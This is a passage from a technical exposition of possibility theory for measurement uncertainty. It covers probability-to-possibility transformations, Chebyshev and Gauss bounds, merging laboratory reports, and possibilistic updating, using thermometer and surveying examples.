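Dubois and colleagues assume that a bettor splits each portion of belief evenly among the outcomes it covers. A colleague might commit 0.4 of their belief to "right" and leave the other 0.6 uncommitted among all three outcomes. Splitting the 0.6 evenly adds 0.2 to each outcome, so the odds are 0.6 for "right" and 0.2 for each of the others. The corresponding possibilities are 1, 0.6 and 0.6. Dubois and colleagues prove that, of all the belief states that lead to the same odds, this one commits the bettor to the least. In general, the possibility of a value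 with probability pᵢ is the sum, over all values j, of the smaller of pᵢ and pⱼ. *A generalization of the symmetrical and optimal probability-to-possibility transformations* (2020) calls this the symmetric transformation and the tightest transformation the optimal one.

| Display is | Probability | Divided by the peak | Tightest bound | From betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
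| one step low | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| one step high | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| wrong either way | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The technician thus has to know where the probabilities came from. A long record of frequencies contains everything there is to know about the noise, so the technician should use the tightest bound, which preserves as much of that information as possible. Odds may overstate what the bettor knows, so the technician should choose the least informative possibility function consistent with them.

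### Only a mean and a standard deviation

Laboratories often know the mean m and standard deviation s of an error without knowing its distribution. The mean and standard deviation still limit how often large errors occur. By definition, the squared distance from the mean averages s². If errors at a distance of t or more occur with probability q, they contribute at least qt² to that average, so qt² ≤ s² and q ≤ s²/t². This is Chebyshev's inequality, and it leads to the function

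f(x) = min(1, s²/(x − m)²).

The possibility that f assigns to an event is at least the event's probability under every distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For any event A, let t be the distance from m to the nearest point of A. Every point of A is at least t from m, so the probability of A is at most min(1, s²/t²). This bound is also the value of f at the nearest point of A, and hence the possibility of A.

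The bound is tight if the function has to treat both sides alike. For example, if the error is 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 spreads high or low with probability 1/8 each, its standard deviation is 1 spread and the probability of an error of at least 2 spreads is 0.25, the most the bound allows. The function is looser than necessary for errors on one side. It gives "at least 2 spreads too high" a possibility of 0.25, but the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability to 0.2.

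Few instruments have noise with three separate lumps. If the noise distribution has a single peak, at the mean, an inequality that Gauss published in 1823 gives a smaller bound. Let t be the distance from the mean in spreads. The possibility is then 1 − t/√3 up to t = 2/√3 (about 1.15), and 4/(9t²) beyond that. The worst case at 2 spreads has probability 2/3 exactly at the mean and the other 1/3 distributed evenly from −3 to 3 spreads. A third of the evenly distributed part is at least 2 spreads from the mean, so the probability of being that far away is 1/9, or 0.111.

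Mauris, Lasserre and Foulloy (2000), in *Distribution-Free Possibility Modelling of Poor Sensor Information*, stack intervals from both inequalities to describe sensors whose noise distribution cannot be identified. They compare the resulting functions by the area under the curve, as Kimchaiwong and colleagues do. The table makes this comparison for the thermometer, with a spread of s = 1 °C.

| What the function assumes | Possibility of an error of at least 2 spreads | At least 3 spreads | Area (in spreads) |
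|---|---|---|---|
| Noise exactly Gaussian (tail curve) | 0.046 | 0.003 | 1.60 |
| Gaussian possibility function G(0, 1) | 0.135 | 0.011 | 2.51 |
| One peak, at the mean (Gauss) | 0.111 | 0.049 | 2.31 |
| Mean and standard deviation only (Chebyshev) | 0.25 | 0.111 | 4 |
| Limits of 3 spreads and one peak at the centre (triangle) | 0.333 | 0 | 3 |
| Limits of 3 spreads only | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The Gaussian possibility function is cautious if the noise is Gaussian, since it allows nearly three times the actual tail probability at 2 spreads and four times at 3. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which large errors are more frequent than in the Gaussian, need more caution than this. At 3 spreads the function allows less than a quarter of what Gauss's inequality allows and a tenth of what Chebyshev's does. It has a larger area than the curve from Gauss's inequality, but a larger area does not guarantee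 more caution about large errors. The Gaussian function is higher near the centre, with a possibility of 0.61 against 0.42 at 1 spread, and lower beyond about 2.2 spreads.

The double-exponential distribution, a common noise distribution, breaks the bound. Its density falls off in proportion to exp(−√2·t) on each side, and the probability of an error of at least t spreads is exp(−√2·t). This probability exceeds the Gaussian possibility, exp(−t²/2), once t is above 2√2, or about 2.83. At 4 spreads the probability is 0.0035, about ten times the Gaussian possibility of 0.0003. A technician who chooses G(0, 1) because the noise distribution is unknown is therefore implicitly assuming that it has thin tails.

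Mauris and colleagues compromise between using Gauss's inequality and assuming a single distribution. They take four distributions that often occur in measurement (Gaussian, double-exponential, triangular and uniform) and draw a simple curve over the tail curves of all four. It falls in a straight line from 1 at the centre to 0.086 at 1.73 spreads, stays at 0.086 out to 3.2 spreads and is 0 beyond. Its area is 2.13 spreads, smaller than that of the curve from Gauss's inequality. But it rules out errors above 3.2 spreads, which double-exponential noise produces about 1% of the time. Mauris and colleagues accept this to get a simpler, more informative curve. Anybody who uses the curve for safety decisions should replace the 0 with a small positive value.

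Converting one kind of knowledge into the other loses information. Someone who knows only the 3 °C limits could work out the largest standard deviation that a one-peaked symmetric distribution can have within them, 1.73 °C, and build the truncated curve from that. The area under that curve would be 3.7 °C, compared with 3 °C for the triangle drawn directly from the limits.

The Chebyshev function depends on an accurate value of s. Suppose the error is 0 with probability 15/16, and +4 °C or −4 °C with probability 1/32 each. The standard deviation is exactly 1 °C, but there is a 52% chance that ten test readings include no large error, and the technician would then estimate s as 0. Chebyshev's inequality does not apply to distributions that have no standard deviation, such as the Cauchy distribution.

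*Revisiting some conventional statistical notions in the framework of possibility theory* (Mauris, 2015) describes a function that needs neither a standard deviation nor limits. It uses one reading X, a guess A made before the reading, and the assumption that the distribution has one peak. If θ is the position of the peak, a value of θ at a distance of k|X − A| from the reading gets possibility 2/(k + 1) when k is above 1, and possibility 1 otherwise. For a reading of 30 °C and a guess of 28 °C, the possibility falls to 0.05 at k = 39, which is 78 °C from the reading. The interval at that level runs from −48 to 108 °C, which is valid but too wide to be of much use. A guess of 29 °C would have halved its width.

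When only the mean and standard deviation are known, the usual probabilistic approach is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that is most spread out by a standard measure of uncertainty. That distribution is the Gaussian, which gives an error of at least 2 standard deviations a probability of 0.046. Under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability can be 0.25. Mauris considers it better founded to use the tightest possibility function that covers the whole family of distributions. He is right when the goal is to bound the frequency of large errors, because the Gaussian figure can be too low by a factor of five. However, the possibility function does not provide a single distribution to simulate from.

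### Likelihoods and losses

The functions so far describe an error that varies from reading to reading, but evidence about a fixed unknown often comes as a likelihood. Dividing the likelihood by its largest value gives the relative likelihood, which is a possibility function. For the coin that landed heads 3 times in 12 tosses, the likelihood is largest at a bias of 0.25. A fair coin makes the observed tosses 0.5¹² / (0.25³ × 0.75⁹), or about 0.21, times as probable as that bias does, so its possibility is about 0.21.

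Dubois and Prade also argue that a set of candidates should receive the largest likelihood of its members. The probability of the data given the set is a weighted average of its members' likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest, whatever the weights. If adding candidates must never lower a set's support, the set must also receive at least the largest likelihood, and only the maximum meets both conditions. A Bayesian would reject that requirement, because adding candidates with low likelihoods lowers the average. The argument is therefore strongest when no weights are available.

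Many methods score candidates without any probability model. An engineer may penalise a candidate temperature by its squared distance from the reading, or a route by its cost. Let ℓ(x) be this penalty, or loss, and let ℓ* be its smallest value. The recipe is

f(x) = exp(−w(ℓ(x) − ℓ*)),

which is exp(−wℓ(x)) rescaled to peak at 1. The strength w, a positive number, sets how much a unit of loss counts, and its choice becomes a problem of its own when nobody knows the noise distribution.

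Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the exponential from a few requirements on how losses should change a possibility function. The main requirements are that the ratio of two candidates' possibilities must change by a factor that depends only on the difference between their losses, and that applying two losses in turn must give the same result as applying their sum once. If g(Δ) is the factor for a loss difference Δ, then g(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = g(Δ₁)g(Δ₂). Because a higher loss must count against a candidate, the solution is g(Δ) = exp(−wΔ). Houssineau and colleagues add that the information in a loss function is often not about anything random, so a possibility function represents it more naturally than a probability distribution does.

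With w = 1/2, taking the squared distance from 20 °C as the loss gives G(20, 1), and taking the plain distance gives exp(−|x − 20|/2), which has heavier tails. An infinite loss gives possibility 0. Conversely, any possibility function f is exp(−ℓ) for the loss ℓ = −log f. The machinist's possibilities of 0.6 for a 101 mm rod and 0.3 for a 104 mm rod correspond to penalties of 0.51 and 1.20, with no penalty for 102 or 103 mm. By the maximum rule, the penalty of a claim is the smallest penalty among the values that make it true.

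### Is the curve as arbitrary as a prior?

A Bayesian can object that this doesn't solve the problem, because the technician who dislikes choosing a prior now has to choose among a triangle, a Gaussian curve and exp(−|x|), and the data don't determine which to use.

For functions that bound a distribution, the choice of curve affects how informative the answer is but not whether it is correct. *Sampling-Based Possibility Theory for Engineering Analysis Under Uncertainty* (Könecke, Schneider and Hanss, 2025) makes this point about the ranking of candidates that its method starts from. The reason is that the proof for the tightest function works for any ranking of the values, as long as f(x) is the probability of all values ranked no higher than x. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 °C, and a technician mistakenly ranks errors by their distance from 1 °C instead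 of from 0. The resulting function peaks in the wrong place and gives an error of 0 a possibility of only 0.52. Its area is 2.33 °C instead of 1.60 °C, but it still bounds the probability of every event, a guarantee that a prior centred in the wrong place does not have.

This reply covers only functions built from a known distribution or from a family that contains the true one, so it does not cover the colleague's 60% confidence, the exponential of a loss, or G(0, 1) for noise of unknown shape. The order of informativeness helps somewhat in those cases. A technician torn between two curves can take the higher of the two values at every error, which gives a possibility function at least as cautious as either. Dubois and colleagues show that if each curve is the tightest bound for one distribution, the higher values also bound every mixture of the two distributions. A Bayesian torn between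 two priors can average them, but the average is lower than one of the priors wherever they differ.

The objection is still partly right, because two curves may both be cautious enough and yet lead to different answers once someone multiplies them by other evidence. The differences are largest in the tails, where there are few data to check the choice. The triangle gives an error of 3.1 °C a possibility of 0, which no later reading can raise, while the Chebyshev function gives it 0.10. If the technician has any doubt about the maker's 3 °C limits, the function has to give errors beyond them a small positive possibility from the start.

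## Transforming, adding and merging uncertain quantities

The crate's owner may have a possibility function for the cube's side and need one for its volume, a surveyor may need the total of two errors, and a laboratory may need to merge two reports about one temperature. Probability theory handles such problems with sums and integrals, and possibility theory replaces both with the supremum.

### Change of variable

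Suppose the owner has measured the cube and describes its side, in metres, by G(1, 0.1). The possibility of a volume is the supremum of the possibilities of all sides that would produce it, or 0 if no side would. Only a side of 1.1 m gives 1.331 m³, so both have possibility 0.61. As with the constant function for the crate, the calculation doesn't need the Jacobian, the correction factor used in probability theory.

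The best-supported side, 1 m, therefore gives the best-supported volume, 1 m³. If the side had a Gaussian probability distribution with mean 1 m and standard deviation 0.1 m, the mean volume would be 1.03 m³ and the density over volume would peak at 0.94 m³. The median volume would be 1 m³, but only because cubing preserves the order of the sides. Houssineau and colleagues use the best-supported value as the possibilistic counterpart of the mean, and every transformation maps it to the best-supported value of the result.

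Several inputs can lead to the same output. If G(1, 1) describes a thermometer's error in °C, a reading that is off by 2 °C can be 2 °C too high, with possibility 0.61, or 2 °C too low, with possibility 0.011. The possibility of being off by 2 °C is the larger of the two, 0.61.

Houssineau points out that a possibility function for a transformed quantity can also be used to obtain one for the original quantity. For example, a technician who has only a possibility function g for the size of an error can give both e and −e the possibility g(|e|). With a probability distribution over sizes, the technician would have to choose how to divide each size's probability between the two signs, because the distribution does not determine this.

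### Joint functions and independence

Describing two uncertain quantities together requires a joint possibility function, which assigns a number to every pair of values. Suppose a laboratory calibrated two thermometers against one reference instrument, which may have been inaccurate. Each thermometer reads either correctly or 1 °C too high, and a fault in the reference would have affected both.

| | Second correct | Second 1 °C high |
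|---|---|---|
| First correct | 1 | 0.2 |
| First 1 °C high | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Marginalising gives the possibility function for the first thermometer alone by taking the supremum over the second's possible states. The result is 1 for "correct" and 0.7 for "1 °C high", and the second thermometer has the same function. Conditioning on a fact keeps only the pairs that agree with it and divides their possibilities by the largest of them. If a test shows that the first thermometer reads high, the second has possibility 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 of being correct and 1 of reading high.

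Two quantities are independent under a joint possibility function if that function is the product of their separate functions. Learning about one then leaves the function for the other unchanged. Houssineau stresses that this independence concerns the information about the quantities, not the quantities themselves. For example, each thermometer has one fixed calibration error, so the two errors do not vary, either together or separately. Houssineau also defines a stronger independence between the quantities themselves, in which fixing one does not restrict the values the other can take. He sets it aside because it is not the useful notion in practice, and a possibility function cannot enforce it.

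A Bayesian for whom probabilities are degrees of belief would also say that independence belongs to the description, but cannot weaken a distribution to obtain it. Kimchaiwong and colleagues note that with possibility functions, a less informative function can always be found under which the quantities are independent. For example, giving each thermometer a possibility of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 of reading high, and multiplying, gives the four pairs possibilities of 1, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.7. None of these is lower than the corresponding entry in the table, so the new function is still a valid description, but it no longer shows that the thermometers would probably be wrong together.

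The other version of independence gives a pair the smaller of the two separate possibilities instead of their product. If each thermometer has possibility 0.7 of reading high, the pair "both high" gets 0.7 under the minimum and 0.49 under the product. No joint function with the same marginals can exceed the minimum at any pair, because a marginal is at least as large as every joint value it covers. The minimum is therefore the least informative choice, and it suits people who know nothing about how two pieces of evidence are related. The name "independence" is misleading, though, because learning that the first thermometer reads high raises the possibility that the second does too from 0.7 to 1, after dividing by 0.7.

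### Adding two errors

A surveyor measures a distance in two legs. G(0, 3) and G(0, 4) describe the errors of the first and second legs in millimetres. A total error of 10 mm could come from errors of 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or any other pair with that sum. By the change-of-variable rule, its possibility is the supremum of the joint function over all such pairs.

Under the product rule, a pair (x, y) has possibility exp(−(x²/9 + y²/16)/2), so the most possible pair with total z has the smallest x²/9 + y²/16. That pair divides z in proportion to the squared spreads, with 9z/25 in the first leg and 16z/25 in the second. Substituting these values gives the total a possibility of exp(−z²/50), which is G(0, 5). For example, a total of 10 mm has possibility 0.135, and its most possible pair is 3.6 mm and 6.4 mm.

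Under the minimum rule, the best pair makes the two possibilities equal, because otherwise moving a little of the error from the less possible leg to the other would raise the minimum. The possibilities are equal when x/3 = y/4, so the legs contribute 3z/7 and 4z/7, and the total has the function G(0, 7). A total of 10 mm now has possibility 0.36.

Probability theory gives the same two numbers for Gaussian errors. The standard deviation of the total is 5 if the errors are independent and 7 if they are perfectly correlated. A surveyor who measured both legs with the same tape, which had stretched by an unknown amount, has a reason to prefer 7.

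Neither rule guarantees a bound on frequencies when the errors are random. If two independent random errors are each described by their tail curve, the tightest bound for a Gaussian, the probability that at least one falls where its curve is 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95², about 0.098. Both rules give this event a possibility of only 0.05, because the other error may be at the peak of its curve, where the possibility is 1. For two errors, doubling the minimum and capping it at 1 restores the guarantee whatever their dependence, because the probability that at least one of two events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

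The product rule fails badly when there are many random errors. Houssineau and colleagues show that the sum of the squares of n Gaussian quantities with centre 0 and spread 1 has the possibility function exp(−y/2), however large n is. The squares of 100 independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 add up to more than 80 in over 90% of samples, but the product rule gives that event a possibility of exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The rule combines evidence about fixed unknowns, and its result is not an upper limit on how often something happens.

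### Averages and the two limit theorems

Averaging readings may not cancel their errors if each error is known only to lie between −1 and 1 °C. Every error in that range has possibility 1, and the average error is 0.9 °C, for example, if every error is 0.9 °C. The average error therefore has possibility 1 everywhere from −1 to 1 °C, however many readings there are. Combining the possibilities by product or by minimum gives the same result here, because every possibility is 0 or 1.

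If G(0, 1) describes each of n errors, the product rule gives G(0, 1/√n) for their average. Among all sets of errors with average a, the set in which every error equals a has the greatest possibility, exp(−na²/2). A hundred readings therefore reduce the spread from 1 °C to 0.1 °C. Under the minimum rule the spread stays at 1 °C.

The argument extends to every log-concave function, one whose logarithm never curves upwards. If the errors have a fixed average a, the product of their possibilities is largest when every error equals a, so the average of n errors has the possibility function f(a)ⁿ.

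Hieu and colleagues prove two limit theorems for quantities that have the same possibility function f and are independent in the product sense. The law of large numbers applies when f is continuous, falls to 0 far from the centre, and is smooth near its best-supported values. As the number of quantities n grows, the possibility function of their average tends to 1 on the whole interval from the smallest best-supported value to the largest, and to 0 outside it. (In several dimensions, the interval becomes the convex hull of the best-supported values.) Each quantity that takes some other value multiplies the possibility by a factor below 1, so only a vanishing share of the quantities can lie away from the best-supported values in the limit. If −1 and 1 are the only best-supported values, the average can settle at 0.3, with 65% of the quantities at 1 and the rest at −1.

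The central limit theorem needs f to be twice differentiable and strictly log-concave, so that there is a single best value μ. The sum of the n deviations from μ, divided by √n, has a possibility function that tends to G(0, σ), where 1/σ² = −f″(μ), the curvature at the peak. The reason is that a scaled sum of t corresponds to an average deviation of t/√n, which by the formula for the average has possibility f(μ + t/√n)ⁿ. Near the peak, log f is approximately f″(μ)/2 times the squared deviation, so the log of this possibility is approximately f″(μ)t²/2. If the curvature is 0, as it is for exp(−x⁴), the limit is the constant function 1, a case that Houssineau and colleagues state separately. For exp(−x⁴), the average still converges to the best value, but at the rate n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

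These theorems explain why averaging narrows the Gaussian function but not the limits of ±1 °C. Only values with possibility exactly 1 remain possible in the limit, and a technician who knows only the limits of ±1 °C assigns possibility 1 to every value between them. That function jumps at ±1 and so does not meet the theorem's conditions, but direct calculation gives the same limit as the theorem would. The speed of convergence depends on the shape of the peak, whereas in the probabilistic theorem it depends on the standard deviation, and so on the whole distribution.

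This dependence is a weakness, because there is usually little evidence about the exact shape of the peak. The triangular function 1 − |e|/3 bounds every noise distribution with limits of 3 °C and a single peak at 0. Because it has a corner at the top, the possibility function for the average error narrows even faster, as 1/n. After 100 readings, an average error of 0.09 °C has possibility 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 0.048. Yet errors distributed evenly from −3 to 3 °C satisfy everything the technician assumed about a single reading, and if they are independent, the average of 100 of them is off by more than 0.09 °C about 60% of the time.

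Terán and Pis Vigil compare the possibilistic law with a law of large numbers for sets of probability distributions, which confines the average to an interval of possible means. For G(0, 1), the possibilistic law allows the average to settle only at 0, while the law for sets allows it to settle anywhere from −1.25 to 1.25, because some of the distributions that the function bounds have means as far from 0 as √(π/2), about 1.25. They show that the assumptions behind the two laws can both hold only if every possibility is 0 or 1, as it is for the limits of ±1 °C. A technician who uses G(0, 1) only as a bound on random errors should therefore expect the wider interval.

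### Merging two reports of one quantity

Two laboratories describe the same temperature, one with G(10, 1) and the other with G(13, 1). Houssineau, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking*, treat the temperature in each report as a separate unknown, write a joint function for the two, and then condition on their being equal. The merged function at x is the joint function at (x, x), divided by the joint function's largest value where the two temperatures are equal.

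With continuous probability distributions this step is ambiguous, because exact equality has probability 0 and the result depends on the limit used to approach it. If the two laboratories' distributions are Gaussian and independent, the merged density peaks at 11.50 when "equal" means "the difference is nearly 0" and at 11.54 when it means "the ratio is nearly 1". The possibilistic calculation needs no limit, because the possibility of the pair (x, x) is an ordinary number.

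If the laboratories' evidence is independent in the product sense, the merged function is the product of the reports, rescaled to peak at 1:

G(10, 1)(x) × G(13, 1)(x) = exp(−2.25) × exp(−(x − 11.5)²).

The second factor is G(11.5, 0.71), so the merged report is centred halfway between the two original reports and is sharper than either. The first factor, 0.105, is the largest value of the product and is called the consistency c of the reports. For two Gaussian functions, c = exp(−(m₁ − m₂)²/(2(s₁² + s₂²))). Updating on data merges a prior with a relative likelihood in the same way.

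Rescaling removes the consistency from the result, so one should report it alongside the merged function. Reports of 10 and 11 °C have a consistency of 0.78, and reports of 10 and 16 °C have a consistency of 0.0001, yet the merged spread is 0.71 in both cases. For comparison, if both laboratories made independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 °C, they would differ by 3 °C or more about 3% of the time. A low consistency indicates conflict, but a high one does not show that the reports are good, since the constant function 1 has a consistency of 1 with any report that has a best-supported value.

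The minimum rule also puts the peak at 11.5 °C, with a height of 0.32 before rescaling. At that stage the minimum is higher than the product at every temperature. After rescaling it is narrower, because the two curves being combined cross steeply at 11.5 °C. The possibility of 10 °C is then 0.03, against 0.105 under the product, and the area under the curve is 1.03 °C, against 1.77 °C. When reports conflict, a rescaled minimum can therefore suggest more precision than the product does. Dubois and colleagues allow functions that do not reach 1 and interpret the shortfall as the amount of conflict. Leaving the minimum at 0.32 would avoid the false precision.

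### Overlapping sources

Suppose the second laboratory had copied the first report, G(10, 1). The product rule would merge the two copies into G(10, 0.71), and ten copies into G(10, 0.32), with a perfect consistency of 1 even though the copies add no evidence. The minimum rule would leave the report unchanged, because the minimum of a function and itself is the same function.

Dubois and colleagues justify the minimum by a similar concern. They consider two people whose betting odds have each yielded a possibility function, without knowing whether the two formed their beliefs separately. They require the combined belief to be at least as informative as each person's, and otherwise as uncommitted as possible. For possibility functions, this requirement gives the minimum.

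Overlap can also arise later, if two sources share evidence and this goes unnoticed. Houssineau, Cai and colleagues give an example that fits two radar stations tracking a ship. G(0, 1) describes the ship's position, and another G(0, 1) describes how far it may move in the next hour. One station working alone would add these and get a spread of √2, or 1.41. Suppose instead that each station holds half of the evidence about the position, which has spread √2, and adds the movement. Each gets a spread of √3, but multiplying their reports gives a spread of only 1.22, because this counts the evidence about the movement twice.

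The solution is to discount evidence before sharing it, by raising its function to a power w between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian function, G(m, s) becomes G(m, s/√w). The result is always a possibility function because its maximum is still 1. For every w, multiplying f^w by f^(1−w) gives back exactly f. If the stations also discount the movement function with w = 1/2, each gets a spread of 2 and the merged spread is 1.41, the correct value.

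The same paper extends this to any connected network in which n stations pass reports only to their neighbours. The stations share out the prior and the movement function using the same weights, which add up to 1, and each uses its own new readings at full strength. They then repeatedly exchange and multiply discounted reports. If the exchanges eventually give every station equal weight, each station's function approaches the n-th root of the function a central computer would have computed from all the data, so raising it to the power n recovers the central result. In simulated tracking of an object amid false alarms, the method located the object more accurately than two probabilistic methods that average the stations' distributions, and was better at telling whether an object was there. It also has a computational advantage when there are several hypotheses about position, because it takes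 powers of a maximum of Gaussians, which are again maxima of Gaussians. The probabilistic methods take powers of a sum of Gaussians, which have no simple form.

When the overlap between two sources is unknown, the discounted product f₁^w × f₂^(1−w) is a safe substitute for their joint function, though only before rescaling. Any joint function with marginals f₁ and f₂ is at most min(f₁, f₂), which is at most the discounted product. With w = 1/2, the two laboratories' reports merge into G(11.5, 1), and merging a report with its own copy leaves it unchanged. Engineers use the same formula to merge probability distributions when they don't know the correlation. If the sources are separate, the method wastes evidence, giving a merged spread of 1 instead of 0.71.

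### When a source may be wrong

Every rule so far requires both reports to be right. If one laboratory may have measured the wrong sample, 11.5 °C is a poor answer, because neither report supports it well. Taking the larger of the two functions at each temperature requires only that at least one report is right. The merged function then has possibility 1 at both 10 and 13 °C and 0.32 at 11.5 °C. Taking the maximum was also the cautious choice for a technician undecided between two curves. For merging reports, however, it has a serious drawback, because a third report can widen the result but never narrow it.

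A middle course is to model the doubt explicitly. Suppose the claim "this laboratory measured the right sample" has possibility 1 and its opposite has possibility 0.2. If the laboratory measured the wrong sample, its report is uninformative and every temperature has possibility 1. Marginalising over the two cases replaces f(x) with the larger of f(x) and 0.2. When the reports are close together, as with 10 and 11, the product of the two modified functions still peaks halfway between them. Once they differ by more than about 2.5 °C, their consistency is below 0.2, and the best-supported explanation is that one of them is wrong. Robust estimators treat outliers in much the same way.

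The table gives the merged possibilities of three temperatures for the reports G(10, 1) and G(13, 1), after rescaling.

| Rule | 8 °C | 10 °C | 11.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | below 0.001 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Minimum | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Product, each report at strength 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Product, each report wrong with possibility 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | 0.14 | 1 | 0.32 |

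### Dempster's rule

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has its own rule for merging sources. Each source divides a total mass of 1 among sets of candidates instead of single candidates. Dempster's rule pairs each set from one source with each set from the other, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the set of candidates they share. It discards the mass of pairs that share no candidates and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

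A possibility function corresponds to masses on nested sets. Suppose a rod is either 102 or 103 mm long, and one report gives these lengths possibilities of 1 and 0.5. The corresponding masses are 0.5 on {102} and 0.5 on {102, 103}. A second report gives possibilities of 0.4 and 1, which correspond to masses of 0.6 on {103} and 0.4 on {102, 103}. Dempster's rule produces masses of 0.2 on {102}, 0.3 on {103} and 0.2 on {102, 103}, and discards the remaining 0.3.

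The plausibility of a length is the total mass of the sets that contain it, here 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for 102 mm and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for 103 mm. The product rule also starts from 0.4 and 0.5 but divides by the larger, which gives 0.8 and 1. Both methods therefore give the same ratio between the values for the two lengths, although they rescale differently. Dempster's result is not a possibility function, because the sets {102} and {103} are not nested and neither length has plausibility 1.

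In his lecture, Houssineau derives Dempster's rule by the same conditioning on equality. In this derivation, each source is a random draw of a set known to contain the true value, so the evidence itself has a probability distribution. The conditioning gives the product rule when nothing about the two reports is random.

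## Updating a possibility function on data

A reading is one more report about a quantity, so the product rule for merging two reports also serves for learning from data. Let f be the prior possibility function, and let L(x) be the likelihood, the probability of the reading y if the true value is x. The posterior possibility function is

f(x | y) = f(x)L(x) / sup f(x′)L(x′),

where the supremum runs over all candidate values x′. This is Bayes' rule with a supremum in place of the sum or integral in the denominator.

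### One reading and three candidates

A technician suspects that a digital thermometer has a constant offset. An offset of 0 °C has possibility 1, 1 °C has 0.5, and 2 °C has 0.2. Long tests of this thermometer model have shown that readings differ from the temperature plus the offset by 0 or +1 °C with probability 0.4 each, and by −1 or +2 °C with probability 0.1 each. The technician puts the thermometer in melting ice, at 0 °C, and it reads 2 °C.

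| Offset | 0 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior possibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the reading | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Posterior possibility | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bayes, prior in the same proportions | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Without an offset, the scatter must have been +2 °C, which happens one time in ten. The largest product, 0.2, is for an offset of 1 °C. Dividing the three products by 0.2 gives the posterior.

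Houssineau and colleagues derive this rule by applying Bayes' theorem to credibility, which combines possibility and probability. "No offset, and a reading of 2 °C" has credibility 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the possibility of no offset times the probability of that reading if there is no offset. The reading alone has the credibility of its best explanation, 0.2. Dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives "no offset" an updated possibility of 0.5.

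The posterior depends on the likelihoods only through their ratios, so dividing them all by 0.4 leaves it unchanged. This gives relative likelihoods of 0.25, 1 and 1. The largest product of prior possibility and relative likelihood is then 0.5, which is the consistency c between the prior and the reading.

If another reading in the ice also gives 2 °C, the technician uses the posterior as the new prior and gets possibilities of 0.125, 1 and 0.4. Processing both readings at once gives the same numbers.

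### How the result differs from Bayes

A Bayesian who starts from the same proportions, 1 to 0.5 to 0.2, computes the same three products and divides by their sum, 0.38. Both methods therefore give the same ratios between the offsets' values and the same best-supported offset. They differ in how they evaluate a set of offsets and remove parameters of no interest.

For the set "no offset or 2 °C", the Bayesian adds 0.26 and 0.21 to get 0.47, and the technician takes the larger of 0.5 and 0.4. These answers are close because there are few candidates. If the best-supported offset had ten rivals, each half as well supported, the Bayesian would give it a probability of 1/6, but its necessity would still be 0.5. So a necessity computed this way is not a lower bound on the probability a Bayesian would assign using the same proportions.

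Suppose that one explanation of the reading involves a hidden switch with ten positions. In one position the reading has probability 0.4, and in the other nine it has probability 0. A Bayesian who considers all positions equally probable averages over them and gives the explanation a likelihood of 0.04. The supremum is 0.4, with no penalty for the nine positions in which the explanation fails to predict the reading. A hypothesis with enough adjustable parts can thus keep a high possibility on almost any data, unless the prior gives each setting a possibility below 1.

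Statisticians who don't use priors already remove unwanted parameters by maximising the likelihood over them, which gives a profile likelihood. Houssineau and colleagues show that the profile likelihood follows from the possibilistic rule with a constant prior. *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures* adds that methods could scale better if they set some parameters to their most likely values instead of integrating over them.

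Extra prior uncertainty also affects Bayesian and possibilistic updating differently. If the technician gave an offset of 2 °C a prior possibility of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the Bayesian probability of no offset would fall from 0.26 to 0.22, although nobody has learned anything about that case. The possibility of no offset would stay at 0.5, and the possibility of "no offset or 2 °C" would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Houssineau and colleagues consider this behaviour important for decisions, because greater ignorance makes more outcomes credible instead of fewer.

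### Why there are several conditioning rules

In probability theory, the probability of x and y equals the probability of y times the probability of x given y. This equation defines conditional probability, and it has one solution whenever the probability of y is above 0. Possibility theorists can combine two possibilities by operations other than multiplication, and each operation leads to its own definition of conditional possibility. Vejnarová surveys the results in *Conditional Independence Relations in Possibility Theory* (1999).

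To compare the rules on the thermometer, the technician can also describe the scatter by a possibility function, dividing the scatter's probabilities by 0.4. The joint possibilities of the 2 °C reading with each of the three offsets are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2, and the reading has possibility 0.5.

Ellen Hisdal proposed in 1978 that the joint possibility of an offset and the reading should be the smaller of the reading's possibility and the offset's conditional possibility given the reading. For no offset, the equation is 0.25 = min(0.5, ?), so the conditional possibility is 0.25, and for 2 °C it is 0.2 in the same way. For 1 °C, the equation is 0.5 = min(0.5, ?), which every number from 0.5 to 1 solves. Zadeh had kept the joint possibilities, which amounts to choosing the smallest solution, and the result may never reach 1. Dubois and Prade choose the largest solution, which raises the top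 value to 1. Using multiplication instead of the minimum gives Dempster's rule, which for possibility functions is the rule at the start of this section. Another rule, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, adds 0.5, the difference between 1 and the reading's possibility, to every joint possibility.

| Rule | No offset | 1 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Dubois and Prade (minimum) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
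| Dempster (product) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.75 | 1 | 0.7 |

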